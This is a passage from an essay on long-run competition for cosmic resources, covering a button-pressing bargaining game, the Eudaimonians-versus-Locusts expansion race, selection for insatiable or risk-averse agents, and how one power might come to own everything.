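A moves first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

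To solve the game, start with B's move. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B presses. A can foresee this. For A, the options are worth:

- 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for pressing
- 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for passing, because B then presses
- 2 for surrendering

A therefore surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk. A could have copied B's willingness to press the button, but A would lose by doing so because it wants to avoid the outcome where nobody wins.

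The following results come from changing what the players want but not the rules. A "tolerant" player values the other's win at 2.

| Who is tolerant | What happens | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Only A | A surrenders | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Only B | A presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Both | Both pass | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Two tolerant players do well because each can trust the other not to press. A tolerant player facing an intolerant one does badly whichever moves first. How badly depends on how risky pressing is. Pressing has a 60% chance of working, so A surrenders only if it values B's win at more than 60% of its own. If pressing worked 90% of the time, A would press.

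Strategy-stealing assumes a constant-sum game, and that assumption fails here. Both players would rather B win than nobody win, or at least B would and A doesn't object, so a player who can credibly risk mutual loss has bargaining power. Dai finds it strange that people who work on AI safety rely so much on strategy-stealing when technological races are obviously not zero-sum.

Greenblatt replied that if people had more or less completely solved AI alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for those who care about long-run resources, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. When Dai brought up Hanson's idea of burning the cosmic commons, Greenblatt added that negotiation should be particularly easy, given the values he expects the parties to have.

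Negotiation could avoid most of the damage, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve anyone's share. In Dai's game, nobody presses the button and the outcome is already Pareto-efficient. If A proposed a lottery instead, B would refuse, because B is certain to win without one. A could change this only by committing in advance to press the button unless B agreed, which is the kind of threat a cautious or altruistic agent may be least willing to make. Greenblatt's reply is a good answer to the question of how much of the universe will survive, but it doesn't answer Dai's worry about who will own it.

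### Good lives against pure expansion

Agents that want different things may differ in how fast they can expand. In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, compared two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible.

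Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can expand like Locusts until they reach the farthest galaxies before they start creating good lives. Each probe would only need to carry some extra instructions. A probe already needs enormous amounts of information to navigate and to build industry at its destination, so the instructions might add a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Variation in the distances between stars, or a few collisions with meteorites, would matter far more.

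The comparison depends on the universe being finite in practice. Suppose the Eudaimonians start d light years from the Locusts and are slower by a fraction δ. If they head directly away from the Locusts, they lose their lead of d light years after travelling about d/δ light years. Beyond that distance the Locusts surround them. The table gives the Eudaimonians' share of a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years if every galaxy goes to whoever arrives first, ignoring luck and the expansion of space.

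| Eudaimonians slower by | Start 10 light years apart | Start 10 million light years apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 49.9% | 50% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 44% | 50% |
| 1 part in a billion | 3% | 50% |
| 1 part in 10,000 | Almost nothing | 44% |
| 1 part in 1,000 | Almost nothing | 3% |

If the handicap is one part in a trillion, as Shulman estimates, the Eudaimonians lose almost nothing. But even a handicap a thousand times larger would be too much between neighbours in the same galaxy, so the result depends heavily on how little the extra instructions weigh. Civilisations from different galaxies can tolerate a much larger handicap.

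Shulman also thinks the Eudaimonians could keep their goals intact as they expand. Living things mutate when they reproduce, but computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct mistakes. Hanson agreed that a group with a large part of the initial frontier could control a large part of whatever remained unburned, provided it first competed as aggressively as everyone else, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe should be easier than finding it in a person.

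Locusts that fell behind the frontier would keep burning resources to catch up. Shulman imagines them dismantling whole solar systems to give a rocket a 1 in 10 trillion chance of doing so. The Eudaimonians would burn resources only while this increased the total they could eventually turn into good lives, so they would have no reason to burn the last places they reached.

That saving could be small if competition at the frontier were intense enough. In the earlier 170-hop example, settlers who burned everything except the outermost layer kept only 2% of the matter. Eudaimonians who matched the Locusts throughout might hold half the territory but have little left to use.

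### Competition that nobody can negotiate away

In a 2025 talk about whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everybody worse off, as when two sides build arsenals that neither wants. Everyone would welcome an agreement, so the remedy is to make agreements easier. In the second, some values put their holders at a disadvantage, and the winners don't want to change anything.

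Locusts belong to the second problem. A civilisation that wants paperclips would agree not to burn galaxies in a race, since it needs them to make paperclips, but Locusts like burning galaxies. Carlsmith imagines Locusts that burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A civilisation that was 1% slower than them would be losing ground everywhere by the edge of the reachable universe, even if it started 165 million light years away. It would have to burn its own galaxies too, or find a way to stop the Locusts.

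Carlsmith gives several other reasons why agents with good values might lose. They may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering. They may have frail human bodies to protect, spend resources on making sure their descendants keep the same goals, or stop to think while others act. He is sceptical of how confidently people tell him that defenders will have the advantage in space. If defenders don't have it, peaceful civilisations would have to keep up with the Locusts' weapons, and Locusts would have no interest in arms control.

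A commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at about 80%, and estimated that leaving Locusts unconstrained would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. The commenter reasoned that whoever arrives first can defend a place with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker sends far more. But the commenter acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge, in which case safety would require giving up some efficiency. The 20% figure assumes that Locusts capture nearly everything if defence is weak and very little if it is strong, and nobody has calculated either share.

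The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating Locusts, or to limit how fast anyone can expand. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this, but it frightens him, because an authority able to prevent new kinds of agents from arising could also impose stagnation or tyranny. He also thinks a universe of Locusts might have some value, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit one another, and perhaps any mind like that is conscious.

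Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers what might prevent an "evolutionary" future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win territorial disputes. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

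Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition would decide the future without any of them, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each later probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who gave each safeguard an even chance would have to put the result at 12.5% or more. To get it below 1%, they would need to be about 80% confident in every safeguard. Assadi recommends no particular numbers. His point is that dismissing the danger takes considerable confidence in at least one of the three.

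A defensive advantage may be the most promising option for agents in space, because it doesn't require anyone to agree. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life without defeating anybody, until farmers had ships that could reach them. Assadi notes that the expansion of space could eventually isolate groups of galaxies in the same way. Agents might compete hard until then and live as they liked afterwards, which is essentially Shulman's plan.

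Beren Millidge (2026) takes a more optimistic view of competition in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so a successful species tends to lose its advantage. Millidge also argues that human kindness and honesty came from competition, because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals that don't.

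He expects cooperative values to evolve only among agents with roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, good communication, and repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated. Agents in neighbouring star systems might meet these conditions. Agents in different galaxies would wait millions of years for each message, and those in separate clusters would eventually have no dealings. Even where the conditions hold, the plankton are evidence only that there would be variety, not that people would value it.

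### Whether satisfied agents lose out

Competition also bears on the assumption that agents never have enough. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that evolution will eventually produce descendants who know that they simply want more descendants, and that people content to pursue their present values with the resources they have will make up a declining fraction of the population. He thinks this applies to artificial minds as well as biological ones, and under almost any government. If a state decided who could reproduce, for example, selection would favour those good at influencing the state. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. This would work only until the civilisation met aliens, and it might cause the civilisation to decay.

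A declining share isn't always a loss. Suppose satisfied agents own 99% of all resources and grow their holdings by 2% a year, while expansionists own 1% and grow theirs by 3%. After about 470 years, each side owns half. By then the satisfied agents have about 11,000 times the resources they started with.

Once every galaxy has an owner, satisfied agents with secure borders can keep what they hold for as long as it lasts. If expansionists seize 1% of the satisfied agents' remaining territory in each round of fighting, the satisfied agents still have 37% of it after 100 rounds and almost none after 1,000. Selection therefore favors agents with endless wants only where borders are weak or territory is unclaimed.

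Satisfied agents may lose the most in the race for unclaimed territory. An agent that needs only a few star systems has no reason to send probes to the other 10^22 stars, so nearly all of them go to agents that do want them. Satisfied agents may also sell what they have, as in the earlier example of an agent that traded most of the universe for insurance. In either case, agents with non-saturating utility will be the ones competing over most of the galaxies, even if they are a small minority and nobody has lost a war.

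It is less clear whether selection would also make their utility linear. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) distinguished independent risks from risks that affect a whole population together. A lineage with many members can ignore independent risks because the losses average out, but evolution should make it strongly averse to shared risks, with roughly logarithmic utility. He suggested this may explain why people worry less about car accidents than about plagues or war.

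Shulman disagreed about the largest risks, arguing that an evolved lineage would value a 1% chance of winning all the accessible resources as much as a guaranteed 1% of them. In *Evolved Desires*, Hanson replied that a lineage's long-run success is the product of its successes over many short periods. Multiplying successes amounts to adding their logarithms, so he concluded that selection leads to logarithmic preferences about each period, whatever the attitude to the final result.

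Dai tested the argument with an example that runs for 3,000 periods. A cautious creature leaves 100 offspring each period. A risky one has an even chance of leaving 1 or 1,000, and all the risky creatures get the same result in any given period. The risky creatures average about 500 offspring per period, so their expected population at the end is far larger. But a typical risky population has 1,500 good periods and 1,500 bad ones, so it ends with 1,000^1,500 = 10^4,500 members, while the cautious population has 100^3,000 = 10^6,000. The chance that the risky population ends up larger is less than 1 in 10^70.

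So a lineage that really had linear utility over its final numbers would take the risky option every time, contrary to Hanson's claim about a wide range of attitudes. It would almost certainly fall behind. Dai concluded that evolution selects for behaviour rather than a single utility function. It favours maximising expected offspring when risks are independent, and the expected logarithm of offspring when everyone shares the risks. Hanson answered that preferences can treat the two kinds of risk differently.

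This suggests that long competition might produce agents that always want more but refuse to stake everything. They would gamble freely over single star systems but would rather settle than fight a war over everything. Shulman's objection still applies to the last great dispute, because no further rounds follow it. Hanson pointed out that evolution can't have prepared anyone for such an event, since nobody's ancestors lived through one. An agent that chose its goals by reflection, or received them from a designer, needn't have evolved preferences.

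### When one agent could hold everything

One agent could most easily take everything before anyone has left Earth. Assadi describes how a country might conquer the world after growing much faster than its rivals, perhaps because it was first to automate research. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That would take a larger relative gain than Britain's. If a country's output grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world's, its share would rise from 15% to about 76%. Even a much richer country may not be able to conquer a rival whose weapons it can't stop. Conversely, a defence against nuclear missiles could let one power dominate without much economic growth.

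A single owner could also emerge peacefully. Countries might gradually hand power to a world government, or agents might merge, as Millidge thinks AIs may be able to do. Even fair bets can concentrate ownership. Suppose A has 99 units and B has 1, and they keep betting one unit on a fair coin until one of them has nothing. One agent always ends up with everything, A with 99% probability and B with 1%, even though each agent's expected holding never changes.

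If one agent takes control before the first probes leave, it can send its own enforcers everywhere, and distance then protects its rule from outsiders. Once several agents have launched probes at close to the maximum speed, none of them can catch the others' leading probes. A later conqueror can still pursue settlers who have stopped, but the longer it waits, the less territory it can reach, because space is expanding. Eventually it can reach only its own cluster of galaxies.

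Once clusters are isolated, agents can't take territory in other clusters, but they can still fight over the cluster they are in. Suppose A and B each own half of every cluster in a set of a million equal clusters. After the clusters separate, A and B fight in each one until one side owns all of it, with even odds and no resources wasted. If the fights are independent, A will almost certainly finish with between 49.8% and 50.2% of the total. If they had instead fought once for everything, A would have finished with all or nothing. Agents with diminishing marginal utility would therefore be safer with their territory scattered across many clusters than concentrated in one, unless a flaw common to all their defences made them lose everywhere.
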